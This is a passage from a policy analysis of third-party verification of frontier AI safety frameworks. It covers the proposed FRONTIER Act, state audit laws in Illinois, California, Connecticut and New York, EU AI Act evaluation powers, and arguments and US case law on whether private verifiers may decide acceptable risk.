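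This leaves a gap between what an IVO can find and what the government can do about it. Suppose an IVO discovers that a developer's biological tests are too weak to detect a dangerous ability. It could reasonably conclude that the developer's risk management is inadequate but be unable to show that a catastrophe is impending. The Secretary would then have no power to suspend the model, and the developer would have no clear duty to improve the tests.

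#### Models below the computing threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations.

The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so its totals could be somewhat higher than a company's own. But if Kaplan's figures count the same things, most of those models would not be "frontier models" under the bill. Anthropic would still have duties as a developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. However, the bill only requires a framework to cover frontier models, and its definition of acceptable risk also refers only to them. An IVO could therefore assess the company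 thoroughly without having a mandate to consider some of its most capable models.

The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the bill lets the official raise the threshold but not lower it. The drafters presumably expected frontier models to keep needing more computing power, and wanted to spare smaller developers as costs fell. Kaplan's figures suggest that better algorithms can make models more capable without taking their computing power over the threshold. Congress could let the official lower the threshold too, or add a test based on what a model can do.

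#### Other objections to the bill

The bill depends on a supply of good verifiers. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so if no applicant qualifies, the duty never begins. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, so Congress would learn of a shortage.

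Even a well-staffed IVO would have to use unreliable assessment methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. Government assessors face the same problem, but the FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to reach a conclusion about adequacy every six months, even if the science can't support one.

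The bill would also displace state law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, third-party audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of laws this section targets. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but if the federal system proved weak, states could not compensate with stricter audits.

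### Illinois audits compliance with the statute

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

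Much of the FRONTIER Act's section 4(c) matches the Illinois audit clause almost word for word, but the federal auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* instead requires the auditor to say whether the developer "substantially complied with the requirements of this Section", meaning the part of the law that governs frameworks and transparency reports.

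An Illinois auditor therefore has to check at least that the framework describes how the company approaches ten listed topics, that the company followed the framework, and that it published the required reports about new models. If a framework left out the risks of using a model inside the company, which is one of the ten topics, the auditor would have to report the omission. A federal auditor working under section 4(c) could leave that to the Under Secretary.

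The Illinois auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good. The law requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards, and a poor approach can meet that requirement. For example, a developer that relied on written microbiology questions could still pass.

The same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. This clause could lead auditors to examine whether tests were sound and safeguards worked, even though the law doesn't explicitly cover those questions. If a developer claims publicly that its safeguards reliably stop novices from getting help with a weapon, for example, a conscientious auditor would want to see test results that support the claim. However, a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds doesn't count as a violation, and a company can avoid this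 scrutiny by claiming less.

The attorney general decides whether to sue, and courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. But the state will generally see a redacted copy of the audit report, while the auditor can see the unredacted material. If a finding depends on a redacted passage, officials may have to either accept the auditor's view or start their own investigation.

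Illinois also lets a developer comply with SB 315 by following federal rules that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, but those rules must include independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. The state could therefore refuse to recognise a federal law that relied on self-reporting. It would lose that choice if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's ban on state requirements.

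### California, Connecticut and New York

California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and state in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the reporting requirement by saying so. The attorney general enforces the law and must find violations through published documents, whistleblowers, complaints or an investigation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group publicly alleged a violation, and no independent auditor had reviewed the records.

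The state has since begun to build a profession of AI auditors through SB 813. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative tracker that carries the enacted text. The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Other accounts of the bill differ, partly because the legislature rewrote it several times.

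SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Applicants must show their expertise, propose their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the law sets no standard of acceptable risk for IVOs to apply. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard from this programme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can consider a favourable audit and still find the company at fault.

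California's second law covers auditors more widely. As enacted, it requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. Auditors must also meet independence standards, and the public can report misconduct. Industry associations, including TechCA, opposed an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405*.

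Illinois will require audits in 2028 but will not license auditors. California will have designated independent verification organizations (IVOs) and registered auditors, but does not yet require frontier developers to use them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicted to MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and said California's laws were a first step towards later audit requirements.

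Connecticut's pilot gives verifiers a more definite job. It is set out in section 47 of House Bill 5222, which became *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a university institute will evaluate the programme, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

Under the pilot, the state sets safety goals, and the IVOs set technical criteria and assess whether AI products meet them, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model. Companies take part voluntarily. The main reward for joining is that those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in private lawsuits. Because the IVOs turn general goals into specific criteria, they have considerable influence over what counts as safe. But the pilot covers products rather than safety frameworks, and a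 company that expects to fail can stay out.

The title "IVO" therefore covers very different roles. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO judges whether a very large developer's risk management is adequate. In Connecticut, it certifies products for companies that volunteer, and in California, it holds a designation that recognises its expertise. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes IVOs mainly as verifying whether companies follow the law. Virginia has yet to choose among these roles and has directed a legislative commission to study how to license such organisations.

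New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its requirements for frameworks and reports on new models are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

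Unlike California, New York has a dedicated regulator. According to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay for the office, and it may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office could plausibly use that power to make developers publish more about the outside assessments they already commission. Requiring them to commission an audit would be harder to justify, since the legislature removed that duty from the bill. For now, the office's own staff will have to check compliance.

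### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or reach, so it can address the problem that Kaplan's figures reveal in the FRONTIER Act.

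Most providers intend to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether each model meets them. At least once a year, they must assess whether they followed the framework and whether it is still adequate. They send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

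The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

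These evaluators supply evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards, but the provider still draws the conclusion. This is a narrower role than an IVO would have under the FRONTIER Act. A provider can therefore receive worrying results from a good evaluator and still argue that the overall risk is acceptable. The AI Office can then challenge that argument.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to evaluate a model itself. It may do so if the documents it has requested are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. It has been able to use these powers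 since August 2026.

The experts work for the Commission, which chooses them and decides what to do with their findings. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

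This arrangement comes closest to letting the regulator delegate a task while keeping the decision. Its main weakness is capacity, because the Commission has to notice a problem, start an evaluation and find suitable experts, whereas an American IVO would be inside the company continuously. Article 92 also requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how it selects and involves experts, and those rules will affect how quickly it can act.

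### What the developers propose

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which shows that at least one company likely to fall under section 5 is willing to have an outsider judge its framework. OpenAI would also benefit from the bill's limits on state law, and it could decline an IVO's recommendations unless later regulations made them binding.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which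 it called "not precise enough".

The advocates have a good case on both licensing and emergency powers. Licensing under the FRONTIER Act gives a public official control over an IVO's methods before the IVO assesses anyone. Without it, a developer could choose an evaluator whose methods no official had approved. The Act also lets the Secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before it could stop anything. A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary orders, but there may not be time for one if a model is already causing harm.

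Amodei's November plan is broader. It would require risk assessments and outside testing. Third-party evaluators would gather evidence inside AI companies, and the government could use it to block risky training before a model was finished. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Resident evaluators and long waits would burden a new competitor more than a large company. A size threshold like the one in section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would partly address this objection, because the most costly duties would fall only on companies that had already spent $10 billion.

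## Whether judging a framework sufficient must remain a public decision

If a verifier's conclusion settles whether a framework is sufficient, the verifier has decided how much danger everyone else must live with. Critics think no private body should have that power, however competent it is. They give at least four reasons. People often treat these as one argument, but some would rule out private judgement altogether, while others would only require the government to set its terms.

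People disagree about who should decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, but hardly anyone objects to a private laboratory measuring what the model can do.

### Risk without consent

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on third parties who have not consented to it. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model, whereas people who take a new medicine accept its side effects in return for its benefits.

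The argument from consent adds two premises to that fact. The first is that only someone with the right to act for people may decide to expose them to a serious risk they haven't accepted. The second is that a government they can vote for has that right, but a company the developer hires does not. It follows that a private verifier can't declare the risk acceptable on their behalf.

A common defence of private certification is weaker for frontier AI. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American body, certifies the safety of electrical goods and many other products, and the manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil thinks this works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they want the certification to be reliable. A frontier developer's customers have less reason to insist on strict testing if the harm would fall on other people.

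But if the argument requires each person's agreement, it would also rule out driving cars and running chemical plants, which governments allow near strangers who never consented. A regulator's decision wouldn't meet that standard either, because some citizens voted against the government, and people in other countries, whom a pandemic would also reach, had no vote. A more defensible version requires only that the risk be authorised by a public process in which the people at risk have some representation. An official who decides each case could satisfy that requirement, as could a legislature that sets a limit and lets private engineers apply it.

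Defenders of private verifiers also point out that American law currently leaves the judgement to the developer, and that the people at risk never agreed to that either. A strict private verifier would leave those people better off, though a good public regulator would be better still. This is a strong reason to accept private judgement as a stopgap in the United States. It is weaker in the European Union, where the Commission can already overrule a developer and a binding private verdict would take a decision away from a public authority.

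### Experts have no special authority over values

A virologist knows better than most voters whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work. But virology can't show how many lives faster medical research would have to save to justify a given chance of a pandemic. If training gives nobody special authority on that question, an expert's answer deserves no more weight than anyone else's, and a process that treats citizens as equals should settle the question.

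Some leading supporters of private regulation accept much of this. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023, later revised), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic warn of a "democratic deficit" when governments leave political trade-offs to private standard-setting bodies. They point to the Franklin Institute, a private body that developed safety standards in 1836 for steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. Its engineers needed little democratic supervision because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. By contrast, the International Organization for Standardization has published statistical measures of bias in AI systems, but people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and regulators settle such disputes.

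Catastrophic risk has something in common with both cases. Almost nobody wants a model to help start a pandemic, and that agreement would be enough if safety required no tradeoffs. But people disagree when reducing risk further means delaying a useful model or withholding it from researchers.

Dean Ball, who favours private governance, makes a similar concession in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He calls the weighing of competing interests "fundamentally political" and assigns it to legislatures. Ball had mainly economic interests in mind, such as those of lawyers and teachers whose work AI might replace, but the point applies at least as well to matters of life and death. The argument also counts against leaving the choice to a regulator, because civil servants have no more special authority over values than auditors do. It favours elected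 legislators, or officials who follow their instructions.

One reply is that governments already rely on private expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, accepts a privately developed standard, DO-178C, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe enough. However, the regulator itself decided that the standard was good enough, and few people dispute the goal of keeping aircraft in the air.

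Juries are a better counterexample, because they show that a legitimate system can leave some value judgements to people who hold no public office. Jurors are private citizens who apply their own views of what is reasonable, and courts enforce the result (Volokh 2026, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*). But jurors come from the general public, and neither side pays them. A few specialist firms whose clients are AI developers would have a much weaker claim to speak for the community.

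The argument therefore leaves experts free to apply values that someone else has chosen. It doesn't determine how detailed those instructions have to be.

### Removing whoever decides

People who decide how much danger the public faces should have to explain their decisions, and should lose their positions if they judge badly. Voters can replace a government, which can usually direct or replace its regulators, but they cannot vote out a verifier. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue more broadly that privatisation cuts the link between decisions and citizens, and so weakens citizens' sense of shared responsibility. In later work, they weigh this loss against the benefits of privatisation and do not treat it as an absolute bar.

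Volokh, who judges privatisation by its results, replies that a government can write accountability into a contract or statute. It could require a verifier to publish its reasons, follow official instructions and give up its role at short notice. Such a firm might be easier to control than an independent agency such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members have traditionally been protected from dismissal by the president during their terms. Politicians may have to change the law to overrule such an agency.

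Public bodies can also serve the public badly. Ball expects a central AI regulator to depend on the companies it regulates for information and gradually adopt their view. Professions that AI threatens could lobby the regulator to slow the technology down. Even a well-designed agency might not get enough money. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. It has struggled with low funding and old computer systems, although both parties support the controls.

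These are real weaknesses, but private verifiers share some of them. They too depend on developers for information, and may depend on them for fees. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable staff, so a public body can acquire expertise when a government makes the effort.

The power to dismiss a verifier is of little use unless somebody can recognise bad work. Weil argues that keeping verifiers honest requires a public body able to second-guess their technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful firms. A government that had such a body would have much less reason to hire verifiers. In Volokh's account of *The Privatized State* (2020), by the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli, a government that stops doing a job gradually loses the ability to do it. Skilled staff leave for the private sector, and eventually the government has to pay outsiders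 to monitor other outsiders.

Weil's dilemma is less severe than it looks, because checking a sample of a verifier's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. But a government still needs some specialists.

Dismissal may also come too late. If a verifier wrongly approves a model and the developer publishes its weights, revoking the verifier's licence a year later would punish the mistake, but anyone could still run the model. To make the judgement properly answerable, the government needs the power to overturn individual findings before developers act on them. An elected government could hold that power over a private firm as well as over a public agency, so this argument isn't a reason to have a public employee make the original judgement.

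### Acts that only public officials can perform

A better contract or a stricter law could answer most of the objections so far. Some philosophers have looked for an objection that no contract could answer. In *The Case Against Privatization*, Dorfman and Harel (2012) argue that private bodies cannot carry out certain government decisions, even when they do exactly what the state orders.

Their main examples are prisons and mercenaries. They argue that punishment expresses a community's condemnation of a crime, and that only someone acting as the community can express it. A company's guard may hold a prisoner for the same number of years as a public guard would, but on their view the confinement is the company's act, so it lacks the public condemnation that was supposed to justify it.

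This requires an account of what makes an act the state's own. As Volokh explains their position, officials must defer to the public's view of what the public interest requires rather than their own. They can do this only if they work out that view together, as members of a shared practice, and stay open to continuing direction from politicians. Someone outside that practice can carry out an instruction well, but still acts on private judgement wherever the instruction leaves room for it.

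Cordelli's argument covers many more activities. It concerns any power to change people's rights and duties, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is free only if no other individual or private group can impose its own will on them.
2. Someone who settles other people's rights and duties imposes a will on them, unless the decision is made in everyone's name and carries out a will that citizens share.
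3. Private organisations have purposes of their own and interpret public instructions in the light of those purposes.
4. They therefore often fail to act in everyone's name, even when they keep to their instructions.

Cordelli illustrates this with WorkOpts, a company that provided welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs, and its parent company demanded an 8% profit. The managers met these terms, but caseworkers ended up with far less time for each person. Cordelli concludes that the managers were not really acting in the government's name, because they interpreted their public duties in light of a profit target the public had never chosen. A verifier could do something similar if it interpreted "acceptable risk" in a way that kept its assessments quick and its clients content.

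Dorfman and Harel's argument applies only loosely to safety frameworks. When a verifier finds that a biological safeguard is strong enough, the work is closer to certifying a bridge than to condemning someone or fighting a war. Their argument is stronger against letting a private firm order a developer to shut down a model, since the state would have to enforce that order.

Cordelli's argument fits better, but only where a verifier's finding changes someone's legal position, as it would if a developer needed the verifier's approval before releasing a model, or if approval protected the developer from lawsuits. If an official receives the finding and then decides, the verifier hasn't changed anyone's rights.

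Both theories have trouble with how governments work. Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies that politicians can't direct, because experts free from political pressure may sometimes serve the public better. Volokh answers that this could equally be a reason to use a private firm. Dorfman and Harel reply that a contractor has a right to act within its contract even against the public interest, whereas an agency has only a mandate, which the public can withdraw. But a contract can let the government withdraw too. Dorfman and Harel also allow that a private firm's employees could count as public officials if the firm gave up its own purposes and deferred completely to the state, though they call this possibility "fantastic".

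Real public offices also fall short of Cordelli's ideal. Vredenburgh argues in *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* that policymaking by bureaucracies faces challenges similar to those Cordelli raises against private firms. If both arrangements are partly illegitimate, a legislator needs to know which is worse, and Volokh finds no answer in the theory. The philosopher Joseph Heath rejects such blanket arguments in *debating privatization*. He thinks a reasonable person would judge some privatisations good, some bad and many in between.

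Cordelli's partial answer is that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a public office that serves private ends is failing at its job, while a company that pursues profit is doing what its owners set it up to do. Volokh would restrain the company by contract, but whoever writes the contract has to foresee what needs restraining. That is difficult for a job-placement service and much harder for a company told to decide whether a new technology's risks are acceptable. This gives the government a good reason to keep the power to direct and overrule a verifier, but it doesn't show that a verifier may never make the judgement.

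### Letting the government set the outcome

Supporters of private regulation reply that the public would make the value choice, because an elected government would state the outcome it wants. Private experts would then compete to find the best way to achieve that outcome and to check that companies have done so. If this arrangement works, it would answer most of these objections.

Clark and Hadfield set out the mechanism in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government licenses several private regulators and requires AI companies to buy services from one of them. That regulator oversees the company directly, and can write conventional rules or develop technology that shapes what the company does. The government sets outcomes and monitors whether the private regulators achieve them. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or more effective methods, and government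 oversight should stop them from competing by being lenient.

Ball's private governance proposal also relies on competing private bodies under government authority, but developers choose whether to take part. Those that earn a certificate get some protection from lawsuits. Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies in most of the economy assume that regulation should be a monopoly.

The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to Weil. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the company that builds a model, the organisation that tests it and the government that sets the standard are all separate. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that participants at a February 2026 workshop agreed that competing independent verifiers are needed. The workshop was about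 developing that system, so their agreement is weak evidence that it would work.

Who judges a framework sufficient depends partly on whether participation is compulsory. In Clark and Hadfield's model, every company the law covers must have a regulator. In Ball's and Fathom's models, participation is voluntary, and a developer that stays out remains the judge of its own framework. The people at risk then get outside scrutiny only if the developer finds the reward for joining attractive enough.

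Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose money. This would encourage insurers to assess the risk of ordinary losses accurately. But Weil concedes that the worst catastrophes would cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums would not reflect them. Weil wants public oversight of those risks. They include some of the main dangers that safety frameworks exist to limit.

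### When the outcome is vague, the verifier chooses

This division of work succeeds only if the government says clearly what it wants. An instruction to keep catastrophic risk "acceptably low" leaves the verifier to decide what is acceptable, the choice the public was supposed to make.

Hadfield and Clark complain that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American guidance on AI risk defines an acceptable level of risk or explains how to measure it. By their own reasoning, a government that licensed verifiers before settling both points would recreate the democratic deficit they want to remove.

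The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a developer's safety practices achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. Unless regulations settle the point, verifiers would also decide how much weight to give a catastrophe. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for letting outside experts "take ownership of technical decision-making", so that the law won't go out of date. That is a good reason to let specialists choose the tests, but the weight a catastrophe deserves is not a technical matter and doesn't change with each new model. Congress could set that weight in law and still let specialists choose the methods.

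An example with invented numbers shows the difference this would make. Two licensed verifiers assess the same model and accept the same evidence. They agree that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people, and that its benefits will save five lives. Verifier A counts every death equally. Verifier B thinks deaths in a mass disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths, and gives each one ten times the weight.

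| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Weight given to each death | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted loss | 1 | 10 |
| Lives saved | 5 | 5 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Neither verifier has made a factual mistake, and repeating their tests would confirm the evidence behind both reports. Verifier B could argue that a disaster on this scale also overwhelms hospitals and damages a society in ways that scattered deaths do not. Verifier A could answer that a victim's life is worth the same however many others die that day. Both views are reasonable, and a biologist has no special qualification to choose between them.

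More testing would resolve the disagreement only if it changed the estimate substantially. Verifier A would fail the model if the estimated chance of disaster rose above 1 in 200, and Verifier B would pass it if the estimate fell below 1 in 2,000. Between those figures, they would still disagree, with A passing the model and B failing it. A developer that could choose its verifier would therefore have a reason to hire A.

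A public rule would remove the disagreement. If the legislature set the weight at three, both verifiers would calculate a loss of three and pass the model, whereas a weight of ten would lead both to fail it. Legislators wouldn't need to understand the model to choose a weight, and they could defend their choice to voters.

The rule would need to specify both the weight and the estimate to use when the evidence supports only a range. Suppose the chance is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The model passes at the lower figure even with Verifier B's tenfold weight, and fails at the higher one even with Verifier A's equal weight. Choosing between those figures means deciding how cautious to be, and here that choice matters more than the weight. Such ranges are probably more realistic than a single number, since developers such as Anthropic often grade these risks in words.

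A good rule would therefore specify which estimate to use when the evidence is limited, and which benefits count. No legislature will foresee every such choice, so whoever applies the rule will still have to make some.

### Ways to share the judgement

Several proposals try to use private expertise without giving a private body the final decision. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) proposes that a verifier's findings be "evidence, not verdicts". Lawmakers would decide which risks need independent checks, and standards bodies would set the criteria for those checks. The verifier would report what it found, and regulators, courts and insurers would decide the consequences. In the invented example, both verifiers would report the same chance of disaster and the same benefits, and an official would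 weigh one against the other.

They point to drug approval as a precedent. Pharmaceutical companies pay fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their trial results, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. For AI, they want verifiers to state any value choices openly. They also want verifiers to be free to report insufficient evidence, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

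Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to a particular version of a system and a particular use. They oppose applying findings to a developer in general, which is hard to reconcile with asking a verifier for one verdict on a developer's whole framework. Their organisations include an AI evaluation foundation and an evaluation company, so they have an interest in the field's growth. But this proposal would give verifiers less power, which makes it easier to trust.

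Treating a verifier's findings as evidence answers the argument about values and Cordelli's argument about rights, provided that an official makes the decision rather than just signing what the verifier recommends. The wording of the assignment also matters, because if the law requires a verifier to confirm that risk is "acceptable", the report will contain a verdict even if the statute calls it evidence.

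With public thresholds and private measurement, the government sets a threshold in advance and the verifier reports whether a developer meets it. For example, a rule might require that no more than a stated share of expert attackers get past a safeguard within a week. This leaves less of the value judgment to the verifier than any other arrangement, and officials don't have to revisit that judgment for each company.

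The drawback of a legislated threshold is that many important quantities are hard to measure. A verifier can count successful attacks on a safeguard, but no test directly measures the yearly chance of a pandemic. A threshold based on what is easy to count can miss the danger, just as written microbiology questions can. Legislators may also avoid setting a limit that shows how many expected deaths they would accept. If they leave the number out, someone with less authority will have to choose it, probably less publicly.

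A third arrangement lets the verifier's overall judgement stand unless a public official overrides it. King describes the FRONTIER Act in roughly these terms, with the Department of Commerce intervening only when a catastrophe is imminent. This would be quick and would save officials' time for the most dangerous cases.

How much control the public keeps depends on when officials may intervene. If they can intervene only in an emergency, an official who thinks a verifier has given too little weight to a catastrophe can do nothing until disaster is close. A broader power to reject any finding, with published reasons, would return the value judgment to someone answerable to the public, and experts would still do most of the assessment.

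Even a broad power to reject a verifier's conclusion can go unused. If officials say nothing, the verifier's judgement takes effect by default, and nobody in government has to defend it. A law could prevent this by requiring a named official to give reasons for accepting a conclusion as well as for rejecting it. The official would need enough time to read the report before the release, and at least a few colleagues who could tell whether it was wrong.

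## What the law allows a regulator to hand to a private body

American constitutional law mainly requires that a private body's conclusion have no effect until an agency agrees to it. It doesn't require officials to explain why they agreed. EU law is stricter about delegating discretion, but still lets private bodies do much inspection and certification. In both systems, the legal risk is greatest when a verifier's conclusion changes what a developer may do before any official has decided.

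A regulator can test a proposed arrangement against the questions below. The American questions concern federal law. State courts apply their own constitutions, and some courts are strict. In 1997, for example, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for pest control. The court listed eight factors for judging such arrangements, including whether the private body has a financial interest and whether a public body can meaningfully review what it does.

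### Does the arrangement give companies power over their competitors?

A 1935 federal law let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on maximum hours and minimum wages that bound the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from losing liberty or property without due process. The Court objected that the law had given this power to private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they were regulating.

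Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld that arrangement because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

A verifier with no stake in any AI company should face little legal risk here. A standards body run by three leading developers would face much more if its rules determined when their smaller rivals could release a model. Independence rules like those in the FRONTIER Act therefore have a legal benefit as well as a practical one.

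### Has Congress let the agency give the decision away?

Agencies can't assume they may delegate their decisions to outsiders. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks established phone companies had to share with new competitors, based partly on whether a competitor's service would be "impaired" without those parts. The FCC made a provisional national finding, then let state commissions decide whether it held in particular markets. A company could ask the FCC to review a state's decision, but the FCC didn't promise to answer.

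The court struck this down. It held that officials may delegate decisions to their subordinates unless Congress indicates otherwise, but need affirmative evidence of authority to delegate them to outside bodies, public or private. Delegating to an outsider makes it harder to tell who is accountable, and the outsider may pursue different goals from the agency's. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2023) credits the opinion with bringing order to an area of law that had looked like "a confusing mess".

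The court recognised three things that outsiders may do without taking over the decision:

- They can gather facts. One agency had hired a contractor to survey residential treatment centres, but decided for itself which centres to certify.
- They can give advice, as long as the agency makes the final decision and doesn't merely "rubber-stamp" theirs.
- They can supply a reasonable condition for an approval. Before issuing a permit to drive on a protected seashore, a federal official could require the driver to hold a similar permit from the neighbouring town.

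The states were defining the markets and applying the legal standard to them, not only finding facts, as the FCC had said. The same distinction applies to an AI assessment. A laboratory that measures how often attackers get past a classifier is gathering facts. But if an agency must decide whether a framework meets a statutory standard and treats a laboratory's answer as final, it is doing roughly what the FCC did.

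This objection disappears if Congress gives the job to verifiers itself, as it would in the FRONTIER Act. The constitutional questions remain.

### Can an official say no before the conclusion takes effect?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private body unsupervised government power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes the test as whether the private body works under an agency with authority over it.

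The Supreme Court applied that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The FCC charges phone companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poorer customers, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit estimates the programme's costs and the phone companies' revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set the charge. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. The nonprofit may not make policy. The Court held that the nonprofit was "broadly subordinate" to the FCC and that the arrangement was constitutional.

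The challengers had complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court found it enough that the nonprofit's proposals needed the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". The FCC's rules even treated the figures as approved if the agency did nothing for 14 days. A regulator that nearly always agrees with its verifier can therefore satisfy the Constitution, provided it has the power to disagree. Justice Jackson doubted in a separate opinion whether the private nondelegation doctrine is viable, according to the law firm Venable (2025).

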